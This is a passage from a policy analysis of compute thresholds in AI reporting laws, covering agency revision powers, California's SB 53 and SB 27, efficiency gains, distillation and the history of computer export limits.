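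Executive Order 14110 similarly defined the models of concern by their dangerous abilities and required the Commerce Department to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department set those conditions, a threshold of 10^26 operations would apply. Three states have since written the same number into statutes that no agency can amend.

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given an agency a narrower power. From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning. If it missed that date, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the separate condition that training had cost more than $100 million. The text LawAI reproduces includes the power to set thresholds, although Arnold and Bernardo later wrote that the final draft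 had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment.

Legislators can limit an agency's discretion with a purpose clause, which states what any update must aim to do. Arnold and Bernardo give the example of a clause that requires an updated rule to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. They also propose that the statute specify what evidence the agency must consider and when it must review the rule, while allowing the agency to act between reviews when necessary.

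For example, a statute could let an agency set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, with a review every January and 90 days' notice of any change. The agency could then raise or lower the present American threshold of 10^26 by up to a factor of ten without new legislation. It could not extend the law to a start-up's training run of 10^24 operations, even if its officials considered the run dangerous.

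### Indexing the threshold

A legislature can also write a formula into the statute so that the number changes without anyone's decision. Suppose the law resets the threshold every January to one tenth of the largest known training run of the previous year:

new threshold = 0.1 × largest known training run

If the largest training run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If the largest run then tripled each year, the threshold would triple too, and the law would keep covering models trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest run. This would prevent the gradual expansion that David Sacks complained of, because a start-up below the threshold would stay below it as long as its training runs grew no faster than the largest run.

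The formula fails when developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in 2027 the smallest training run that can produce a model with some dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations, and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Largest run in the previous year | Indexed threshold | Smallest run that produces the ability | Does the indexed threshold cover that run? | Does a fixed threshold of 10^26 cover it? |
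|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 | No | No |

In this example, indexing makes under-inclusion worse. The fixed threshold misses the smallest dangerous run after two years, but the indexed one misses it after one. Each year the indexed threshold triples while the compute needed for a dangerous run falls by two-thirds, so the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows ninefold. An indexed threshold therefore suits only a legislature that mainly wants to watch the few largest developers.

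The formula could also fail because of the shift from larger pre-training runs to reasoning at the time of use. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) sees this shift as a challenge to rules based on pre-training scale. If models improved through such reasoning while the largest training run stopped growing, the index would stay flat despite the improvement.

The word "known" in the formula also causes trouble. Leading laboratories keep their compute figures secret, and an outside estimate three times too high would make the threshold three times too high. If one developer carried out an exceptionally large run of 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and might exempt all its rivals. Legislators could require developers to report their figures confidentially, and could reduce the effect of a single run by using the average of the five largest.

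An early version of SB 1047 tried to account for gains in training efficiency directly. As passed by the California Senate in May 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That performance standard would have stayed fixed as the compute needed to meet it fell. The Assembly later replaced this provision with the $100 million cost condition. LawAI notes that the original provision guarded against missing capable models, while the Assembly's version instead avoided covering models that were cheap to train.

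LawAI compares relative definitions of this kind with the approval of generic drugs, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is similar enough to a drug already on the market. But AI developers would have to compare test scores rather than chemical composition. The tests from 2024 are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, so the provision would have needed someone to keep the comparison up to date.

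### Expiry dates and planned review

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to vote again if they want to keep a law, and they can use that vote to correct the trigger.

The drawback of an expiry date is that a divided legislature may fail to renew a rule most of its members support. It also gives an advantage to anyone who wants the rule to lapse. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes an unusual use of an expiry date in the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years after enactment. If Congress then did nothing, the states would regain their powers, so companies that wanted a single national rule would have the most reason to seek a new vote.

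A reporting law would be safer if its threshold expired but the duty to report remained. The statute could have an agency set the threshold if legislators had not confirmed or changed it after three years. Opponents of reporting would then gain nothing by blocking a vote on the threshold.

Scheduled review aims to give whoever revises the rule better evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys American environmental, health and safety rules. According to its abstract, old rules should fit current knowledge. A scheduled review achieves little if nobody has gathered the information it needs, so under planned adaptive regulation the government decides at the outset what it needs to learn, collects that evidence while the rule is in force, and uses it to revise the rule.

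Drug licensing provides a worked example. Under traditional licensing, a regulator approves a drug after trials, and most later patients take it without anyone studying the results. Oye's *Lessons of the Past* (2016) contrasts this with adaptive licensing, in which the regulator approves a drug earlier but conditionally, limits it to patients for whom the likely benefits justify the risks, and follows them through registries and electronic health records. The regulator then adjusts the drug's label and licence. Oye presented the example at a conference whose proceedings, IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), also cover self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

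Reporting duties fit this approach well because the reports give the agency evidence for revising the rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks to inform future policies.

But developers report only on models the law already covers, so an agency that relies on those reports to review the rule would tend to find reasons to narrow it and few reasons to widen it. The agency would also need information about models below the threshold, perhaps by asking a sample of their developers for a short report.

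### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments create a market in regulation. The government would set the goals, such as a limit on a particular risk, and license private organisations to work out how to meet them. Developers would have to hire one of these organisations, but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

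A private regulator is attractive because it could replace an outdated test within weeks, without rulemaking or a vote. It could also pay enough to recruit people who would otherwise work for AI companies. Under a reporting requirement, it could both decide which evaluations a developer must run and check that the published results were accurate.

Competition among verifiers could also push standards down, because a developer might choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, so their design reduces the government's need for expertise but still requires officials who can tell a good verifier from a bad one.

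California has been moving towards outside checks on AI. Proposals reported in June would set standards for third-party assessments (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*), and by mid-September Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would have the state assign evaluators to large developers, Newsweek reports. This would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it would also give evaluators less reason to compete on quality.

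A law still has to specify which developers must hire a verifier, because verifiers who made that decision would be choosing their own customers.

### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would give an agency more power to adjust AI rules than any of the three state laws now does. The bill would also go well beyond reporting, since its main aim is to slow the use of AI to develop more capable AI. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. The legislature has yet to consider it, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

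The reporting part would require developers to publish monthly accounts of how they divide their computing resources between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify these accounts. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the reports would also cover the capabilities of frontier models and include surveys of employees on how much AI speeds up their work.

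The bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027, such a developer could devote no more than a set percentage of its compute to frontier research. It would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting period.

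From July 2027, SB 27 would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services limit the pace of AI progress in other ways, or require developers to devote a minimum share of compute to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. These conditions resemble the limits Arnold and Bernardo recommend, although the bill would apply them to restrictions as well as reports.

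Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but their main objection is to its fixed threshold. The cap and the waiting period cover only models above 10^25 operations. They think better methods may already let a new model below that threshold outperform the older, larger models that companies could use after a delay of several months. Developers could then do their research with smaller models that the limits don't cover, so letting the office tighten those limits would do little good.

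The reports could also be easy to manipulate. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half its chip-hours for research and half to serve customers, and runs the customer models in a less precise number format that lets each chip perform twice as many operations per hour. Research then takes half of the chip-hours but only a third of the operations. Under a 40% cap on research, the company would comply if it measured operations but not if it measured chip-hours.

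Outside verification of the reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and Lifland and colleagues say the regulator would have no auditing power of its own before then. During that period, an agency deciding whether to change the limits would rely on figures from the companies it regulates.

The timetable may slip. California statutes normally take effect in January of the following year unless two-thirds of each chamber pass them as urgent, so a start in April 2027 would require broad support. Newsweek adds that the Great American AI Act could conflict with parts of the California proposals if Congress adopted it as drafted. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill. Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support it, though one at OpenAI had doubts about compute caps. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but writes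 that he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier because he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation.

### Predictability, expertise and capture

An agency that can change a threshold at any time makes it harder for companies to plan training runs months ahead, and the uncertainty may deter investors in smaller developers most. Arnold and Bernardo reply that regular reviews, fixed procedures and limits on the size of any change can remove most of the surprise.

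These protections would slow the agency somewhat. A year's notice before every change would give developers certainty but bring back part of the lag that the agency was meant to remove. This trade-off is easier to manage for reporting rules than for restrictions. A company that unexpectedly comes under a reporting law has to prepare documents, many of which it should already have, whereas one that unexpectedly comes under SB 27's cap might have to reorganise its research. Legislators could therefore let an agency change reporting rules at short notice and require longer notice for anything stricter.

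An agency may also lack the knowledge to use its power well. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Arnold and Bernardo acknowledge that state agencies may not have the capacity to update technical definitions, and recommend choosing a competent body and giving it data, money and access to experts. If a legislature grants the power without the budget, the agency will probably revise the rule carelessly or not at all.

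An agency that relies on experts risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Few people understand frontier AI well, and they move between government, research and companies. For example, one *Trust but Verify* writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to staff an agency with experts who had no ties to the companies, though they are not evidence of wrongdoing.

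Requiring an agency to publish its reasons and take public comments makes capture easier to detect, and statutory limits reduce how far a captured agency can weaken the rule. Keeping the decision in the legislature would not avoid the problem, because companies lobby legislators too, and legislators usually have fewer technical staff to question what they hear. But capture of an agency can be harder to notice, since a small change to a definition attracts less attention than a bill.

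### What *Loper Bright* changed

American courts have made delegation harder. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) concludes from this that Congress can no longer leave it to agencies to define terms, so legislators must get definitions right in the statute itself. If that were correct, there would be little case for agency revision at the federal level.

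The Court, however, distinguished between an agency that interprets an unclear law and one to which Congress has expressly given discretion. Suppose a statute requires reports on "advanced AI models" without defining the term, and the Commerce Department reads it to mean models above 10^26 operations. A court could now reject that reading and substitute its own. If the statute instead required reports on models above "a threshold that the Secretary shall set by regulation and review each year", the Secretary would be using a power that Congress expressly granted. A court would then mainly ask whether the choice of threshold stayed within the statute's limits and had adequate reasons.

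*Loper Bright* therefore makes vague delegation riskier and explicit drafting more important. A related rule, the major questions doctrine, has a similar effect. Courts will not accept that an agency has authority over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it, and LawAI thinks that defining frontier AI could plausibly qualify in some regulatory contexts. Mark and Scher (2025), in their analysis of American law on AI, say that an agency's authority must come from Congress and that a flexible agency must also be fast. These requirements can conflict, because an agency that expects a lawsuit will spend longer building its record before it acts.

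Both doctrines concern federal agencies. State courts apply their own rules to bodies such as California's Office of Emergency Services, so *Loper Bright* would not directly limit the powers in SB 27.

### The power to loosen

An agency that can lower a threshold to cover more models can usually raise it to cover fewer. If the statute sets no upper limit, officials hostile to the law could raise the threshold to 10^30 operations and exempt every developer without repealing the statute. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 shows how quickly a rule can end when it depends on the executive alone. SB 27 would give its powers to an office under California's governor, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, or a later governor might use them differently.

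The same can happen to numbers set by statute. Congress raised the bank-size threshold in 2018, before Silicon Valley Bank's fastest growth. But it did so by a recorded vote after public debate, so voters could at least see who was responsible.

Legislators can limit how far the agency can loosen the rule by setting a ceiling, such as the 10^27 in the earlier example. They can also let the agency extend a reporting duty on modest evidence but require stronger evidence to remove it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest the opposite asymmetry for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These might be exempt unless officials showed that they materially increased a specific risk.

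A ceiling on the reporting threshold would restrain a careful agency as well as a hostile one. If ordinary training runs eventually passed 10^27 operations, officials would need the legislature's permission to focus on the few most advanced models. That delay may be acceptable for a reporting duty, because it would mainly cause unnecessary paperwork. It would be harder to justify for a cap on research, where a limit that nobody could relax in time might hold back useful work.

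## How fast a compute threshold loses touch with capability

An agency that can revise a compute threshold has to decide how often to change it and whether to raise or lower it. Those decisions depend on how fast training runs grow, how fast developers learn to produce the same capability with less compute, and how much capability comes from compute that the law does not count. Researchers have measured the growth of training runs fairly well and the efficiency gains roughly, but they have hardly measured the uncounted compute.

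### Growth in training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the largest training runs take about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the European threshold and the higher American one.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass a fixed compute threshold. It first estimates the compute used in the largest training run of each future year from spending on the computing cluster, performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed relative to the largest as it has been since 2010, and that the number of notable models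 released each year will grow by 18% annually.

The median projection is 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Projections for 2027 range from about 10 models, if investment stalls, to 80, if AI proves lucrative for many companies. Projections for 2030 range from 61 to 528.

Kumar and Manning divided the total stock of computing power available for AI among models of different sizes. They forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median forecast for the same date is roughly 140, near the top of their range. The two forecasts share some historical data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but both show the count growing faster each year.

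Raising the threshold once would not help for long. Epoch AI expects more than 100 models to exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030, so a threshold ten times higher than the present one would still cover nearly half as many models. A threshold indexed to the largest training run, as described in the previous section, would keep the number of covered models small. Epoch AI expects only about 11 notable models released in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run.

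### The count so far

Epoch AI's list of actual models is shorter than the projections might suggest. It names 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that might have. Of the 33, only Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the second estimate speculative. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which brings the number of models above the American threshold to three.

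Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025, so it cannot confirm or refute a projection of 30 models by 2027, but it does show how little outsiders know about training compute. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10. It gives no number for eight of the speculative cases, which are mostly reasoning and video models.

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. Its final estimate is the median across tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 could easily be above the American threshold.

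The method also overestimates compute when a developer has found a more efficient way to train, because the model scores as well as one trained with more compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because efficiency gains would probably have made the figure too high. An official who relied on outside estimates would tend to think that a compute threshold covered the best models when it did not.

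If the largest publicly known training run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 3 came out in February 2025, it would have reached about 8 × 10^27 operations by December 2026, some 16 times the figure for Grok 4. Either companies are keeping very large runs secret, or they have put their new computing power to other uses.

A shortage of chips cannot explain it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The cluster of 16,384 H100s described earlier could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year, so all of OpenAI's chips together could perform about a hundred times as many. But the company also needs chips to run experiments and serve around a billion users.

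Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before starting a long training run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. SB 53 counts the operations used to train a model and to modify it later, but it does not mention the experiments used to work out how to train it.

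### Gains in efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose a certain ability takes C operations today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same ability takes:

C / g^t

The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is therefore:

t = ln 10 / ln g

If g is 3, this gives 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. An ability that takes 10^26 operations in January 2027 would take 10^25 in early 2029. A developer could then build a model with that ability using a tenth of the compute in the American threshold.

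Epoch AI puts the published estimates of g between 1.8 and 5.3. These figures match the two ends of a single study's uncertainty range. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 results that language models released between 2012 and 2023 had achieved on standard tests of text prediction. They fitted an equation in which a model's score depended on its size, its training data and the year of its release, and used the effect of the year to estimate how much less compute a later model needed for the same score. Their best estimate was that the requirement halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If the requirement halves every m months, then:

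g = 2^(12/m)

The best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the round figure of 3. A halving time of 14 months would make the annual factor 1.8, and one of five months would make it 5.3.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives a lower figure, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that rate in 2020 for image recognition. They retrained successive designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a model from 2012, and found that by 2019 this took 44 times less compute. Their method is cleaner than a statistical fit because it holds performance fixed and measures the compute directly. But they studied small image classifiers, and the reporting laws are about large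 language models.

The last column of the table shows how much compute a developer would need in December 2026 to match a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the White House chose its threshold. The calculation applies each rate to the 3.1 years between those dates.

| Estimate | g | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 4.4 years | 2 × 10^25 |
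| Text prediction, low end | 1.8 | 3.9 years | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Round central figure | 3 | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Text prediction, high end | 5.3 | 1.4 years | 5.7 × 10^23 |

At all these rates, a model can now match the ability that officials tied to 10^26 operations in 2023 with far less compute than the American threshold. At the two lower rates, the European threshold of 10^25 would still cover such a model, but at the central rate the model would fall below it by a factor of three.

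At the same central rate, a model trained in December 2026 with just under the threshold of 10^26 operations would be roughly as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^27 operations using 2023 methods. So the most capable model that a developer can train without being covered improves every year, even if the law stays the same.

At these rates, keeping the threshold within a factor of two of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability would mean lowering it every 5 to 14 months. California's yearly review would be about frequent enough at the slow end of that range, provided that legislators acted on each recommendation at once.

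The table is a rough guide. The text-prediction study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and efficiency may not keep improving at a constant rate. The average also hides differences between companies, since developers keep their best methods secret. Much larger figures, such as Epoch AI's finding that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, cannot be used as values of g in the formula. They measure the cost of using a finished model, which also falls as chips get cheaper.

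### Reinforcement learning and modified models

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 total, but a modest amount of it can add a great deal of ability. DeepSeek's R1 used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training. A developer that spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and the same share as DeepSeek on later stages would finish at about 8.8 × 10^25, still below the 10^26 threshold. Even if the later stages turned an ordinary chatbot into a strong reasoning model, they would raise the legal count by only about a quarter.

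The law appears to cover some modified models without covering the developers that modified them. In the text the California Department of Technology has published for its review, the compute count for a modified model includes the original training run. So if a start-up downloads and fine-tunes a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result is still a frontier model, however little compute the start-up added. But a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The start-up has not, so it appears to have none of a frontier developer's duties. If its fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards, it would not have to report that.

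### Distillation

Distillation takes little computation compared with training a leading model from scratch. Suppose a company has a model with one trillion parameters that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It uses this model to write one trillion tokens of training material. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the material costs:

2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The company then trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the new material:

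6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller model is below both the American and the European thresholds, and would be even if the law also counted the operations used to write its training material, which total 6.2 × 10^24. A legislature could bring it above the American threshold only by adding the larger model's own training. But that rule would cover every small model that learned from a large one, including many that are harmless. Reason Foundation notes that New York's original bill limited this effect by covering smaller models only if they cost at least $5 million to build.

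Distillation can also help a competitor catch up faster than better methods alone would allow. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best model with downloadable weights six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. At g = 3, a developer seven months behind the leader would need about half the leader's compute. A follower that also trained on the leader's outputs might need much less, and a compute threshold would then cover the leader but not the follower.

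### Computation spent on answers

A reasoning model can use a thousand times as much computation on a hard question as on an easy one. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, while a million tokens of reasoning take 8 × 10^17. The training compute is the same in both cases. Users can get more out of the same model by letting it make many attempts, or by connecting it to software for searching, running code and keeping notes. Extra attempts help most when the user can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or fails.

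*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European threshold, the former American order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none attaches any duty to the computation a model uses when answering. In its example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations for a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 for one that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the real reduction must vary by task. If a hundredfold reduction were typical, it would equal about four years of efficiency gains at the central rate.

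The user must pay for the computation again with every question. This makes the method less attractive for a product with millions of users, but it would hardly deter someone who needs a single answer, such as a working attack on a bank. The cost is also falling. According to the same collection of Epoch AI's findings, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold.

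A legislature could respond by imposing duties on the use of models as well as on their training. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use and judged that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a state determined to evade it. This weakness matters less for a reporting law, which mainly concerns companies that operate openly. But monitoring individual queries would intrude on users' privacy, unlike counting the operations in a training run.

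### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is the best evidence that these changes have already moved leading models below the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, who disclosed this on 4 December, gave no figures for individual models, so we can't tell whether they were just below the threshold or far below it. He also did not separate the effects of better pre-training, reinforcement learning and distillation. His statement also supports his company's proposed threshold of 10^25 for large developers. However, Anthropic said something similar in 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick, in a correction that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.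 It added that future models would be much bigger.

The efficiency estimates make the disclosure plausible. Training Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. After 22 months of progress at the central rate, a developer could match it with about 6 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. At the low rate, the developer would need 1.6 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. But matching Grok 3, a model from February 2025, would not have advanced the frontier in 2026, so Anthropic must have had faster efficiency gains, better methods than xAI to begin with, or a large contribution from the later stages of training.

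Under SB 53, Anthropic remains a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But it must publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially changed frontier model. The law would not require one for a Claude model that used 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, even if it were the most capable model in the world at release.

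Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover such a model for a while. If a leading model takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train today, efficiency gains at the central rate would let a developer reproduce it with 10^25 in about 18 months. The lower threshold would also cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The proposal limits this over-inclusion by applying only to large developers.

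### Too low and too high at once

A fixed threshold can be too low for one model and too high for another on the same day, because developers differ in how much capability they get from each operation. Suppose one model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train with methods from 2023, and a second took 6 × 10^25 with methods ten times as efficient. The second would perform like a model that needed 6 × 10^26 operations with the older methods. The American threshold would cover only the first, although the second is more capable. Raising the threshold to 4 × 10^26 would remove the first model from the law without adding the second. Lowering it to 5 × 10^25 would add the second, but also every mediocre model between the new threshold and the current one.

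Over time, a compute threshold would have to rise to keep singling out the largest training runs, but fall to keep covering models with the same ability. When the White House chose 10^26, the threshold was almost five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, the largest model on Epoch AI's list at that point. A threshold in the same position relative to Grok 4 would now be about 2.4 × 10^27. One that still corresponded to the ability officials had in mind in 2023 would, at the central rate, be about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly 700 times lower. California's threshold is between the two, too low to pick out only the largest runs and too high to catch every model that can do what a 10^26 model was expected to do.

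SB 53 does not specify which of these numbers California should choose. It tells the Department of Technology that the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests that the threshold should follow the leading models. But a leading model no longer needs one of the largest training runs, so even a threshold that tracked those runs perfectly could miss some leading models. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it is covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, and on the third if inspectors can see the records. These criteria may therefore favour keeping a compute threshold even as it becomes less accurate.

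### Which error matters more

For a reporting duty, missing a capable model is a more serious error than requiring an unnecessary report. Epoch AI's median projection is 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. At the hypothetical cost of $500,000 per report used earlier, reports on all of them would cost about $118 million over several years. In the same example, a report on one dangerous model was worth $50 million, so the system would pay for itself if it caught three.

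The workload looks manageable too. Between 2028 and 2030, the projection adds about 78 models a year, or three every two weeks. There would be more reports than models, because Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants once, whereas SB 53 requires a new report whenever a developer substantially changes a frontier model. Even with four reports per model, an office would receive about six a week, which would burden a handful of officials but not a properly staffed agency.

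The law's purpose supports the same conclusion. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and his co-authors, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Surplus reports on ordinary models add little to that evidence, but they don't make the rest less useful. If the rule misses the most efficient developers, however, the state will have a record of large training runs but a distorted picture of what AI can do, and it may underestimate the risks.

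Reason Foundation worries about the opposite failure, in which routine filings become "bureaucratic sludge" and hide the real warnings. Its example is the quarterly summary that large developers must file even when nothing has changed. Regulators could address this without raising the threshold, by asking for less in each report or letting developers of plainly outclassed models file a short form. The case for a higher threshold is stronger where coverage brings heavier duties, because needless coverage then burdens developers more. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and the European Union requires developers above its threshold to reduce risks as well as describe them.

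In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from California's advisers to expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies. If every developer had to report incidents, the state would not need a compute threshold to decide who reports, but it would still need some way to decide which models to examine most closely.

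## How numerical limits aged in other technologies

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers above a set speed, and officials had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers reached it. American rules on AI chips, stored email, automated vehicles and drugs faced related problems, but they applied under different conditions, and different bodies had the power to change them.

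### Speed limits for exported computers

A computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon, so American exporters needed a licence to send the fastest machines to many countries. The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed calculated from a machine's design. The AI thresholds instead count all the operations in a training run.

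In 1992, the department set the threshold for a high-performance computer at 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's research service. The Bureau of Export Administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in *Computers* (1994). The United States had wanted 2,000, but it coordinated its threshold with Japan, the other main manufacturer, and Japan would not agree to a threshold that high.

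In January 1996 US officials sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Most of the disputes that followed were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers in Tier 3, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers there.

Russia soon obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre, and a Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute. Congress tightened the rules in a defence act that became law in November 1997. The act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Several agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. The department also had to check each of these computers after delivery.

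The president could raise the 2,000 level, but first had to send Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level could take effect only 180 days after the report.

The table shows the successive limits. Those from 1996 onwards are for Tier 3 countries.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | When the change took effect |
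|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1992 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | At once |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military customers; 7,000 for civilian ones | January 1996 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian | Civilian limit at once; military limit in early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | By August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all customers | At once, but the level for advance notice rose only in February 2001 |
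| January 2001 | 85,000 | January 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions in about eight years, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. On average, the limit rose by a factor of about 2.4 a year, doubling about every ten months.

### The desktop computers of 1999

President Bill Clinton raised the Tier 3 limits in July 1999, after three and a half years without a change. The Commerce Department could apply the new civilian limit immediately, but the new military limit and the new level for advance notice could not take effect for about 180 days (Federal Register, 1999).

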